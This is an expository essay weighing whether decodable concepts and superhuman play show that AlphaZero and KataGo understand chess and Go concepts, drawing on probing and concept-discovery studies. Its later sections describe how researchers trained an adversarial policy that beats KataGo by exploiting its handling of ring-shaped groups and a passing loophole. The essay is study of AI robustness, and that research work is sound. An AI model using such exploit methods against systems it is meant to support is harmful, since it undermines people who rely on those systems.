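# Whether decodable concepts and superhuman play show that a game-playing AI understands

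## The argument from readable concepts and strong play

Computer programs now play chess, Go and several other board games better than the strongest people. The best known of the self-taught programs is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no human games to copy, and it reached its strength by playing against itself. Its skill lies in a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts gradually. Nobody can read what such a network has learned about chess the way one can read the evaluation rules that programmers wrote by hand for older engines.

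Researchers have a way of looking inside all the same. They write down a human concept, for example "this side can capture the opponent's queen", and test whether a simple statistical model, which they call a probe, can predict from the network's internal activity whether the concept applies. For many chess concepts it can. Put that next to the playing strength and a conclusion suggests itself:

1. A probe recovers the concept C from the network's internal activity with high accuracy.
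2. The system plays at a superhuman level.
3. So the system robustly understands C.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, ran such probes on AlphaZero's chess network. They did not draw the conclusion in this bare form, and they say explicitly that their method measures correlation, not causation. The argument is still appealing because each premise seems to supply what the other lacks. A program might win by searching millions of positions with a crude evaluation, so strong play alone proves little about concepts. A successful probe alone proves little about skill, since the network might carry information that has no effect on its play. Together, the premises suggest that the system plays well because it has grasped what good players grasp. That explanation goes beyond the premises, and a critic can challenge it on three points.

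The decoded variable may not be C. The network could encode another quantity that agrees with C in nearly all positions, and a probe would score almost as well on it. McGrath and colleagues concede that testing a probe on fresh positions ensures that such a stand-in generalizes, but cannot distinguish it from the concept. In this report, a "near match" is a variable that is right on almost all ordinary positions but wrong on some class of cases.

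The network also need not use the variable. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of an AlphaZero-style player of the connection game Hex, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) write, "Information may be encoded but not used." A probe only reads the variable, so to show causal use, a researcher has to change or remove it and see the network's output change.

The match may also hold only in familiar positions. The extension of a concept includes every case to which it correctly applies, however rare, but researchers score probes on samples, and samples of ordinary play contain few unusual positions. This worry overlaps with the worry about near matches. If a variable goes wrong on one rare class of positions, one could say either that it never represented C or that it represented C but failed there, and accuracy figures do not settle which description is right.

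### How an AlphaZero-style player works

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the design. A network with weights $\theta$ takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value $v$ estimates the result of the game as a number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both outputs are computed from one shared stack of layers, so people call the parts that produce them the policy head and the value head (or, more loosely, the policy network and the value network).

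The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It looks ahead by a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule for KataGo, a freely available Go program of the same family. Starting from the position on the board, the search walks down the tree, and at each of its own turns it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

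$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, p(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average of the value estimates in the branch below move $c$, $p(c)$ is the policy's probability for that move, $N$ is the number of positions in the tree from the current point of the walk downwards, $n(c)$ is the number of those that lie below $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far. The right-hand term favours moves that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has explored little. The rule is reversed at the opponent's turns. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the program adds it to the tree. At the end, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, meaning the one for which it has examined the most positions. Search can therefore find a capture that the policy rated as unlikely,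 but only if it visits that move, and the network's estimates determine which moves it visits.

Training is by self-play. The weights start out random, and the program plays both sides of each game with search. For every position it stores the search's final distribution over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the eventual result, $z$. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

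The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the actual results, the middle term pulls the policy towards the move probabilities from the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for the network to learn from. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, separately for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. As *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out, a network that has learned one of these games cannot play another well, so a claim about what "AlphaZero" understands is a claim about one particular network.

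Nothing in the training loss rewards human concepts as such, so if one appears in the network, it is because it helps to predict good moves and results. The program also trains on the positions it reaches in its own games. McGrath and colleagues describe measures used to vary these games for the chess network they probed, such as choosing moves at random for the first thirty turns, in proportion to how often the search had visited each move. Even so, the network gets very little practice with the kinds of positions that both sides avoid. Such positions are off-distribution, meaning rare or absent in training.

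### What a probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without altering what they measure. In the chess version, a concept means any function from positions to numbers that the researcher writes down beforehand. McGrath and colleagues give the simple example of the bishop pair, which is 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop and 0 if not. They took positions from a large archive of human games, computed the concept's value for each, ran each through the trained network and recorded the activations, 16,384 numbers at every layer. Without changing the network, they then used up to 100,000 of these positions to fit a weighted sum of the activations, $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}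 + b$, to the concept's values, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

The score comes from a further 30,000 positions that played no part in the fitting. For a graded concept such as mobility it is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c$ is the true value, $\hat{c}$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always gives the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the researchers balanced the two classes and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0; a score of 0.9 then means 95% of positions right. A concept is decodable when a probe does well on held-out positions like these. McGrath and colleagues admit that no line between 0 and 1 marks the point at which a concept is definitely present.

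A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio tried their probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline. McGrath and colleagues compared theirs with probes that read the raw board and with probes for random targets. Lovering and colleagues shuffled the cells of each Hex board in a fixed way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. They counted only the accuracy above what a probe reached on the shuffled boards.

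Everything that is true of a position already follows from the position, so the network cannot add information about C, but its layers can put that information into a form that a very simple probe can read. A high score above baseline shows that they do this for positions of the kind the researchers sampled, which is useful to know but is much less than understanding.

### Groups, liberties and capture in Go

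The strongest evidence against the argument comes from Go. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones do not move after they are placed. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines, not diagonally, form a group. An empty point next to any stone in a group is a liberty of the whole group. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and each player scores her stones plus the empty points that only her stones border. John Tromp gives these rules in *The game of Go*, and Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version in their experiments with KataGo.

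On a small board with columns A to E and rows 1 to 5, White has stones on C3 and D3, which touch and so form one group. Six points surround them: B3, C2, C4, D2, D4 and E3. Black has a stone on every one of these except E3, so the white group has a single liberty. If it is Black's turn, a stone on E3 captures both white stones. White can prevent this if she moves first by playing E3, which gives her a group of three stones with two liberties, E2 and E4, so Black can no longer capture it in one move.

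A group can also become permanently safe by enclosing two separate empty points. Players call such a group alive. To capture a white group of this kind, Black would have to fill both points, but a black stone on either one would have no liberties, while the white group would still have the other point as a liberty.

The definition of a liberty applies to groups of any size or shape. The same rule determines whether "Black can capture this group next move" is true of two stones in a row or forty stones in a ring. For a network, however, the two cases may differ greatly. Silver and colleagues remark that liberties suit the convolutional layers of these programs because each such layer combines a point with its immediate neighbours. But information about a liberty at the far end of a long group then has to travel across the board layer by layer. McGrath and colleagues make the same observation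 about a bishop's long diagonal in chess. A network could plausibly learn a shortcut that is correct for compact groups but unreliable for sprawling ones.

### What "superhuman" means, and of what

Calling a program superhuman is a claim about its results against particular opponents. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against other programs. It lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, lost eight to the shogi program Elmo, and beat an earlier version of DeepMind's Go program by 60 games to 40. The comparison with people is indirect, since AlphaZero beat programs that beat people.

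Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo is superhuman by comparing it with an older program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top thirty. An early KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and later versions are stronger again. They estimate KataGo's Elo rating at about 4,500 when it uses 512 playouts per move, each playout being one walk down the search tree. That is more than 600 points above the best human of the time, and a lead of 400 points means winning about nine games in ten. This reasoning depends on strength being transitive, so that whoever beats the champion also beats everyone the champion beats. Transitivity fails in rock-paper-scissors, and Wang and colleagues show that it can fail in Go too, with a program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

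A win rate is an average over the opponents and positions a player has faced. Game theorists also use exploitability, which is how much more an opponent could gain by playing the best possible reply to this one player than it would if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute this exactly for a game as large as Go, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training an opponent against a fixed player and seeing how hard it is for the opponent to learn to win. A player can have an excellent win rate and still be highly exploitable, and people ordinarily use "superhuman play" to refer to the win rate.

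The premise about the probe and the premise about playing strength also concern different systems. McGrath and colleagues call AlphaZero's network superhuman "when the network is paired with Monte Carlo tree search", but they probed the network alone. Search makes a large difference in strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network without search plays like a weak professional, at roughly 2,740 Elo, and that the program passes the human level only beyond about 128 playouts per move.

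The distinction between the network alone and the network with search matters because the two can differ on a single concept. Lovering and colleagues set up Hex boards that a player wins only by using a given pattern, and tested the policy with and without search at many stages of training. The policy with search began to pass before the policy alone did. For part of training, then, the whole program could act on a concept its policy had not yet learned, by trying out the moves. One can repair the argument by attributing understanding to the network with search throughout, but then the probes are evidence about only one component of that system. One can instead attribute understanding to the network alone, but KataGo's network without search plays at the level of a weak professional.

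### What robust understanding requires

Lovering and colleagues use "understanding" in a modest sense: a system understands a concept if it recognises it and exploits its implications during play. In a stronger sense, a system robustly understands a concept if it tracks the concept in every case it covers, acts on it, and keeps doing so in unfamiliar and hostile conditions. The definition includes hostile conditions because an opponent in a game is free to look for positions in which the other side goes wrong. Occasional mistakes need not rule out robust understanding, since all human players make them, but failure across a recognisable class of cases does.

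This epistemic notion of understanding concerns what one may expect of a system and how far to rely on it. It does not imply that the system is conscious. Some recent philosophy supports this usage. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that people have the concept of understanding in order to keep track of robust competence, and counts being able to say what would happen under different conditions as a sign of it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which is about language models, ties understanding to sound internal circuitry that controls the output, and makes it relative to a task and a stated range of cases. Within that range, attributing understanding to a system gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust what it does. The two accounts differ slightly, because the second allows the range of cases to be as narrow as one likes, while robust competence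 has to extend beyond a narrow range.

There are three answers to the argument. One is that self-taught players of this strength really do learn human concepts, as the chess probes indicate, because those concepts help them win. Another is that a system that loses to a plan any amateur can see through lacks the relevant concept, even if a probe can decode it. The third is that understanding is partial and comes in degrees, which is close to what *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls "fractured" understanding, a patchwork of pieces that are each reliable in their own region.

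## The case that strong self-taught players learn human concepts

Researchers had found human-like features inside neural networks before anyone looked for them in AlphaZero. Some image classifiers contain single units that respond to snow or to mountain tops. But people had chosen the labels for the training images, so the networks could have taken the categories from those labels. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess without human games or labels, which is partly why McGrath and colleagues chose it. Any human concepts in its network did not come from human data. They most likely came from chess itself, since noticing that a queen is about to be captured helps a player win.

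### Probing every layer at every stage of training

McGrath and colleagues trained a twenty-layer chess network for a million steps and saved a copy every thousand steps. They assembled 209 concepts. Of these, 93 come from Stockfish 8, whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand as a sum of terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and other features. Most of these terms count as several concepts because they have separate values for White, for Black and for the difference between them, and for different phases of the game. The researchers programmed the other 116 concepts themselves. These are mostly narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen, or how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

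The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, an archive of human play. For each concept, each layer $l$ and each training step $t$ that they examined, the researchers fitted a separate probe by solving

$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n^{l,t}+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1+|b|\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_n^{l,t}$ is the activations that position $n$ produces, $c_n$ is the concept's value there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps most weights at zero. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function first turns the weighted sum into a probability. Each concept's held-out scores form a grid, with layers along one side and training steps along the other. McGrath and colleagues call these grids "what-when-where plots".

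Each grid has two baselines, the raw board at layer 0 and the network with random weights at step 0. McGrath and colleagues make the comparison with random weights clearer in the 2022 journal version of the study. The probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere. The positions and the fitting procedure are the same across a grid, so a difference in score between two points must come from a difference in what the network has computed.

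### Concepts that appear and concepts that fade

Most strikingly, a linear probe of AlphaZero's activations can learn to predict Stockfish's total score, which combines all the hand-written terms into one evaluation of which side is better. Early in training the probe can hardly predict the score, but its accuracy starts to climb after about 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, McGrath and colleagues obtained an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers, which means the probe accounts for more than three quarters of the variation in a score that other people had designed for another program.

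Scores for many other concepts begin to rise at around 32,000 training steps. In the trained network, these scores usually increase over about the first ten layers and then level off. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers are choosing moves or computing something outside their list of concepts. They repeated the analysis on a second training run with a different random start, and the grids of scores looked much the same.

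Some of the decodable concepts require the network to work out what could happen next. A mate threat, for example, exists when the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the side to move passed. Detecting one requires considering the opponent's possible moves and the replies to them, yet a probe predicts mate threats with high accuracy, and the accuracy keeps rising through the layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, rather than leaving all look-ahead to the tree search. A separate method, which breaks the activations into recurring patterns without predefined concepts, gave results consistent with this. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. However, most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

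Several pawn concepts score poorly even at their best, such as the number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its bishop, and a few concepts stay close to zero throughout. The network may lack these concepts, but a low score from a sparse probe is weak evidence of that. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen by activity at the square where the queen stands. A probe limited to a few non-zero weights will cover the squares where queens are most often lost and ignore the rest, so it will score below 1 even though all the information is present. The sparsity penalty may affect pawn concepts most, because pawns are numerous and spread across the board.

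The concepts that fade are harder to interpret. In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's threats, material difference and imbalance (a term that compares combinations of pieces) peak in an early layer and then drop sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities as intermediate steps, then either discards them or re-encodes them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. This is plausible, and it is consistent with the view that the network relies on these concepts to play. But the fading also happens over training. In the journal version, they note that as AlphaZero gets stronger, its representation of threats first becomes more correlated with Stockfish's human-written formula and then less so.

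### A capturable queen in the largest errors

McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where a probe at layer 10 of the fully trained network made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In twelve of these positions, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen.

The explanation lies in how the two programs search. When Black captures first in an exchange of queens, White is a queen down until she recaptures on the next move. Stockfish searches to the end of a sequence of exchanges before applying its evaluation formula, so the formula never has to account for a pending capture. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of the exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. The researchers had fitted the probe to reproduce Stockfish's number, but the activations it read apparently also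 reflected the coming recapture, which shifted its estimate in White's favour.

McGrath and colleagues report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, so they did not pick it for being a neat example. They expect such cases to be exceptional, because many errors will simply be failures of the probe. The example is still valuable for the affirmative view, because the disagreement has a chess reason that a human player would recognise at once, and on that point the network's assessment is more sensible than the formula's. But it shows just as clearly that the variable inside the network is not Stockfish's score, since the two differ on a recognisable class of positions.

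### Concepts, playing strength and the value estimate

The argument for understanding needs a connection between the concepts and good play, and McGrath and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for one. They first tried to predict the network's own value estimate from concepts, with the formula

$$\hat{v}=\tanh\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}+b\right)$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ now lists the values of several concepts in a position, and the fitted weights $\mathbf{w}$ show how much each one contributes to the prediction. With only the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as inputs, the weights settle close to the piece values that beginners learn, after about 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's broader terms as inputs, material starts to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000 steps onwards, which is also when many of them become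 readable from the activations.

The other evidence comes from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study. Before seeing any of the probe results, he looked at samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network. He concluded that the version at 16,000 steps lost to the one at 32,000 because it misjudged material in complicated positions. He thought the main difference between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was a better grasp of king safety, and that by 128,000 steps the program judged much more reliably which attacks would succeed. His account places material before king safety, as the fitted weights do. The gain in strength between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was large. In a set of games from sharp, tactical openings, the later version won 82.3% and lost 4.1%.

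Neither result establishes that the network uses the concepts. Material and king safety decide games, so any accurate estimate of who is winning will correlate with them, however the network arrives at it. Kramnik's account has the advantage of describing how the program behaves, but it too is a human description, and the difference he describes might have another cause inside the network.

Comparing AlphaZero's training runs also suggests that the rules of chess, rather than accidents of training, determine which concepts a strong player acquires. The two runs that the researchers probed agree closely on when and where the concepts emerge, while runs differ in their choice of moves where the game leaves that choice open. For example, Black has two well-regarded replies to the Ruy Lopez opening, which are about equally good according to chess theory. Two of the four networks that the researchers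 trained gave about 90% of the probability to the Berlin defence, a knight move, and the other two gave between 85% and 90% to a pawn move on the edge of the board. The order in which people discovered things seems to matter much less. In recorded games from before 1800, almost everyone opened with the king's pawn, and players broadened their choice over the following centuries, whereas AlphaZero began by treating all twenty first moves alike and then narrowed them down.

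### Concepts that nobody wrote down in advance

A probe can only find what the researcher thought to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero for ideas that chess players do not yet have. They define "concept" differently, as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another and that helps with a task. They represent each concept as a direction in activation space, without first specifying what it means in chess.

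To find such directions they used the tree search. In a given position the search prefers one line of play and rejects others, and Schut and colleagues assume that some concept lies behind the preference. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ those after $t$ moves of a clearly worse one. They look for the sparsest vector $\mathbf{v}$ on which the chosen line always scores at least as high:

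$$\min\ \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+}\ \ge\ \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

A vector of zeros would satisfy this inequality as printed, so a working version has to rule that out. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the chosen line with several bad ones that branch off at different depths narrows the possible vectors further. The researchers applied the method only to positions in which the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. This selects for knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late, when it was already very strong.

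Most of the resulting vectors are useless or fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. For each vector, they collected positions that exemplify it, which they call prototypes. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that preferred the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. In the examples they show, it improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

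The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then counted the independent directions in the activations. In the last shared layer, there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the raw boards were nearly equal (728 and 730). They then reconstructed each candidate vector from the main directions in each set and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

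The novelty measure compares two collections of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea can count as novel even if a human player has already had it. In one prototype, AlphaZero puts a bishop where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to a square it could have reached directly. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players have long used such moves to provoke weaknesses, but they consider the follow-up new. White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and simply goes on developing pieces. The sacrifice works only if Black's pawn has advanced to chase the bishop, and otherwise loses.

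### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first spent two hours solving four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes showed that the reasoning was wrong.

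The percentages below are the published ones. The puzzle counts are inferred from the study's design: twelve per stage for three players and sixteen for the fourth.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. If the hour of study had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still be a one in sixteen chance of all four improving, so the result is only weak evidence that the study helped.

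A bigger worry than chance is that the players may have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. The puzzles in the last stage were different from those in the first, and Schut and colleagues admit that difficulty may have varied. They describe no control group, so we can't tell how much the players would have improved from practice alone. The grandmasters might also have learned something more general than the concepts, such as that AlphaZero often plays quiet moves and readily gives up material. The experiment with the student network controlled for this by comparing the results with training on random positions. A matching control for people would be to show some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then test them on the same final set.

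The players' written comments support the claim that some of them learned something specific. One player failed all four puzzles on the concept with the provoking bishop move, then explained the point of AlphaZero's plan, and later solved two of four new puzzles. There were also failures, such as a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move on another concept before the study period but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write that the results "suggest an improvement", where the earlier version had "show". With only four participants, the study makes it credible that the strongest players can learn some of these ideas from a few examples, but it cannot establish how often this works or how large the effect is.

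Probes show that a researcher can read a known quantity out of the network. The teaching experiments add further evidence about understanding, because researchers used an unlabelled vector to choose positions from which another network, and perhaps a grandmaster, could learn to play new positions better. That would be odd if the vector had no chess content. However, the grandmasters never saw the vector, which served only to choose the puzzles. They saw lines from the tree search, so any knowledge they gained came from the network and the search together.

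A comment by one of the players also indicates which human concepts a self-taught program is unlikely to learn. In a position that was a draw with best play, AlphaZero chose a move that forced the draw immediately. The grandmaster, who would have played on because Black risked nothing and White could still go wrong, remarked, "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play." AlphaZero had trained only against itself, so little in its training would have taught it which draws are hard for a tired human to hold. If players learn whatever concepts help them win, a self-taught program should share the human concepts that are useful against any strong opponent but lack those that depend on human weakness.

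### The inference to the best explanation

A network that started with random weights and was trained only to predict moves and results came to represent checks, mate threats and capturable queens in a form that a simple probe can read. It did so at about the time its play improved sharply, and the same happened in a second run. The concepts could not have come from human games. Defenders of the affirmative view can argue that the most natural explanation is that winning at chess requires keeping track of these things, and that the network plays well partly because it does so.

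This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well the alternatives explain the results. The probes probably don't create the appearance of concepts themselves, because the same probes score much lower on the raw board and on an untrained network. A more serious alternative is that the concepts are a by-product. A network that works out where every piece can move will make many facts about the board easier to decode, including facts that never affect its choice of move. The control with random numbers can't rule this out, because random numbers have no connection with the board. A better comparison would be a property about as complicated as "the queen can be captured" but useless for winning, such as whether the number of squares that both sides attack is even. If training made this property equally easy to decode, we could infer little from decodability about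 what the network relies on.

A third possibility is that the probe has found a confounder, a property that closely matches the concept. McGrath and colleagues concede that probing cannot distinguish the two. They write that the usual remedy is to change one while holding the other fixed, but this is awkward in chess. For example, if a queen can be captured but also shields her own king from attack, moving her to safety exposes the king to check, so one cannot remove the concept "the queen can be captured" without introducing another. Changing the network's activations directly avoids that problem, but may produce a state that never occurs in play. Schut and colleagues did this and found that strengthening a concept's direction in the activations could help the network solve puzzles on that theme.

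The inference is more convincing for concepts that follow from the rules, such as check, mate threats and the capture of a queen, than for king safety or the total score. A program that failed to register the rule-based concepts in ordinary positions would lose quickly, so the network's match with them is unlikely to be an accident, and the network is unlikely to ignore what it has computed. Stockfish's formula is only one way to codify king safety and the total score. Other engines use different formulas, and McGrath and colleagues point out that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to Stockfish's. An $r^2$ of 0.75 shows substantial agreement with Stockfish 8, but it is unclear what else would have to be true for this to count as agreement with "the" human concept.

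McGrath and colleagues claim less than the argument needs. They say that AlphaZero develops representations closely related to a number of human concepts, if a concept counts as represented whenever it can be predicted linearly from a layer. In the journal version, they say that many concepts can be reconstructed "at least in part". They take this as a reason to expect further study of the network to be worthwhile, and describe their understanding of the system as far from complete. The claim that AlphaZero understands also requires that the represented variables are the human concepts and that the network plays well because of them. The inference to the best explanation gives both additional claims fair support for simple tactical concepts and weaker support for the rest.

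This evidence gives almost no support to the word "robustly". A variable that was right about captures in every position self-play produces, but wrong in some strange formation, would have earned the same reward in training. Positions from human games would hardly have exposed the difference, since neither player was looking for positions where a neural network goes wrong.

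## The case that a simple defeat reveals a missing concept

Wang and colleagues looked for such positions in Go. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it learned to win by capturing large rings of stones that KataGo had ample time to save. The Go expert on their team thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves. Sceptics conclude that, despite its wins, KataGo never grasped something basic about capture.

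### An opponent trained against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a finished KataGo network, the "victim", whose weights stayed fixed, whereas in self-play both sides improve together. The adversary trained only on positions where it was the one to move, since training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The result is an adversarial policy, a player that has learned to beat one fixed opponent and may play badly against others.

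The adversary searched ahead as an ordinary self-play program does, except that it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's policy head instead of its own network. This required it to run KataGo's network on any position, though it never had access to the weights. Otherwise it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo without search, because an adversary that loses every game learns little. They moved it on to a stronger version whenever it was winning more than half of its games. Once it could beat the strongest network, they gave that network more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

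The first adversary Wang and colleagues trained had found a less interesting weakness. It secured one corner, scattered a few stones in KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules in force the scattered stones made it lose most of its territory. This trick won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were as good as captured and given KataGo the win. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players therefore doubted the exploit was real. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. That makes the failure genuine, but it concerned when to stop under a scoring convention, so it is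 weak evidence about whether KataGo has the concept of capture.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside the territory it was certain to keep. The first adversary lost all its games against this defended version. They trained a new adversary against it, which learned to attack rings of stones.

### How a ring of stones gets captured

The team's expert analysed one game move by move. KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary began to build a small white group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead, meaning that White could not prevent its capture, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, White slowly encircled the surrounding black stones. These now formed a closed ring, called a cyclic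 group, with white stones both inside and outside.

For more than a hundred moves, KataGo did nothing decisive about this. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. After that move, the ring could not escape, and the remaining 109 moves changed nothing. The expert considered the saving moves trivial for any human at KataGo's usual level. This is one strong player's judgement, and Wang and colleagues report no experiment testing beginners on such positions, but the position is simple enough to make the judgement credible.

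In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture, too late to save the game. In 25 games that the adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, Wang and colleagues found that the last chance to avoid defeat came about eight moves before the ring could be captured.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
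|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Undefended | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is rough because it comes from only 50 games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to about 83%. Even the lower end would be remarkable against a program that examines 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary examined 600 positions per move throughout.

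More search helps in easier cases. Wang and colleagues took ten decisive positions, from games against an earlier copy of the adversary, where KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In five positions from games it had won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search presumably uses few of its visits on lines in which White captures it, which would explain why it misses a sequence of eight moves that seems well within its reach.

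KataGo seems to have one specific weakness rather than a general inability to handle odd play. Wang and colleagues wrote simple scripts that played random moves near the edge, filled the board in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. None of them did well against the defended version, or against the undefended one once it had at least four visits. The adversary's own results also suggest a specific weakness. In ten sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it beat the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits eight times, usually by more than 100 points, and lost the other two games by more than 150. It relies almost entirely on capturing one group and has little else if that group survives.

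### People against the adversary and against KataGo

The adversary itself is a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The game records are on *Human games*, a page on the same website. The team also let the public play the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

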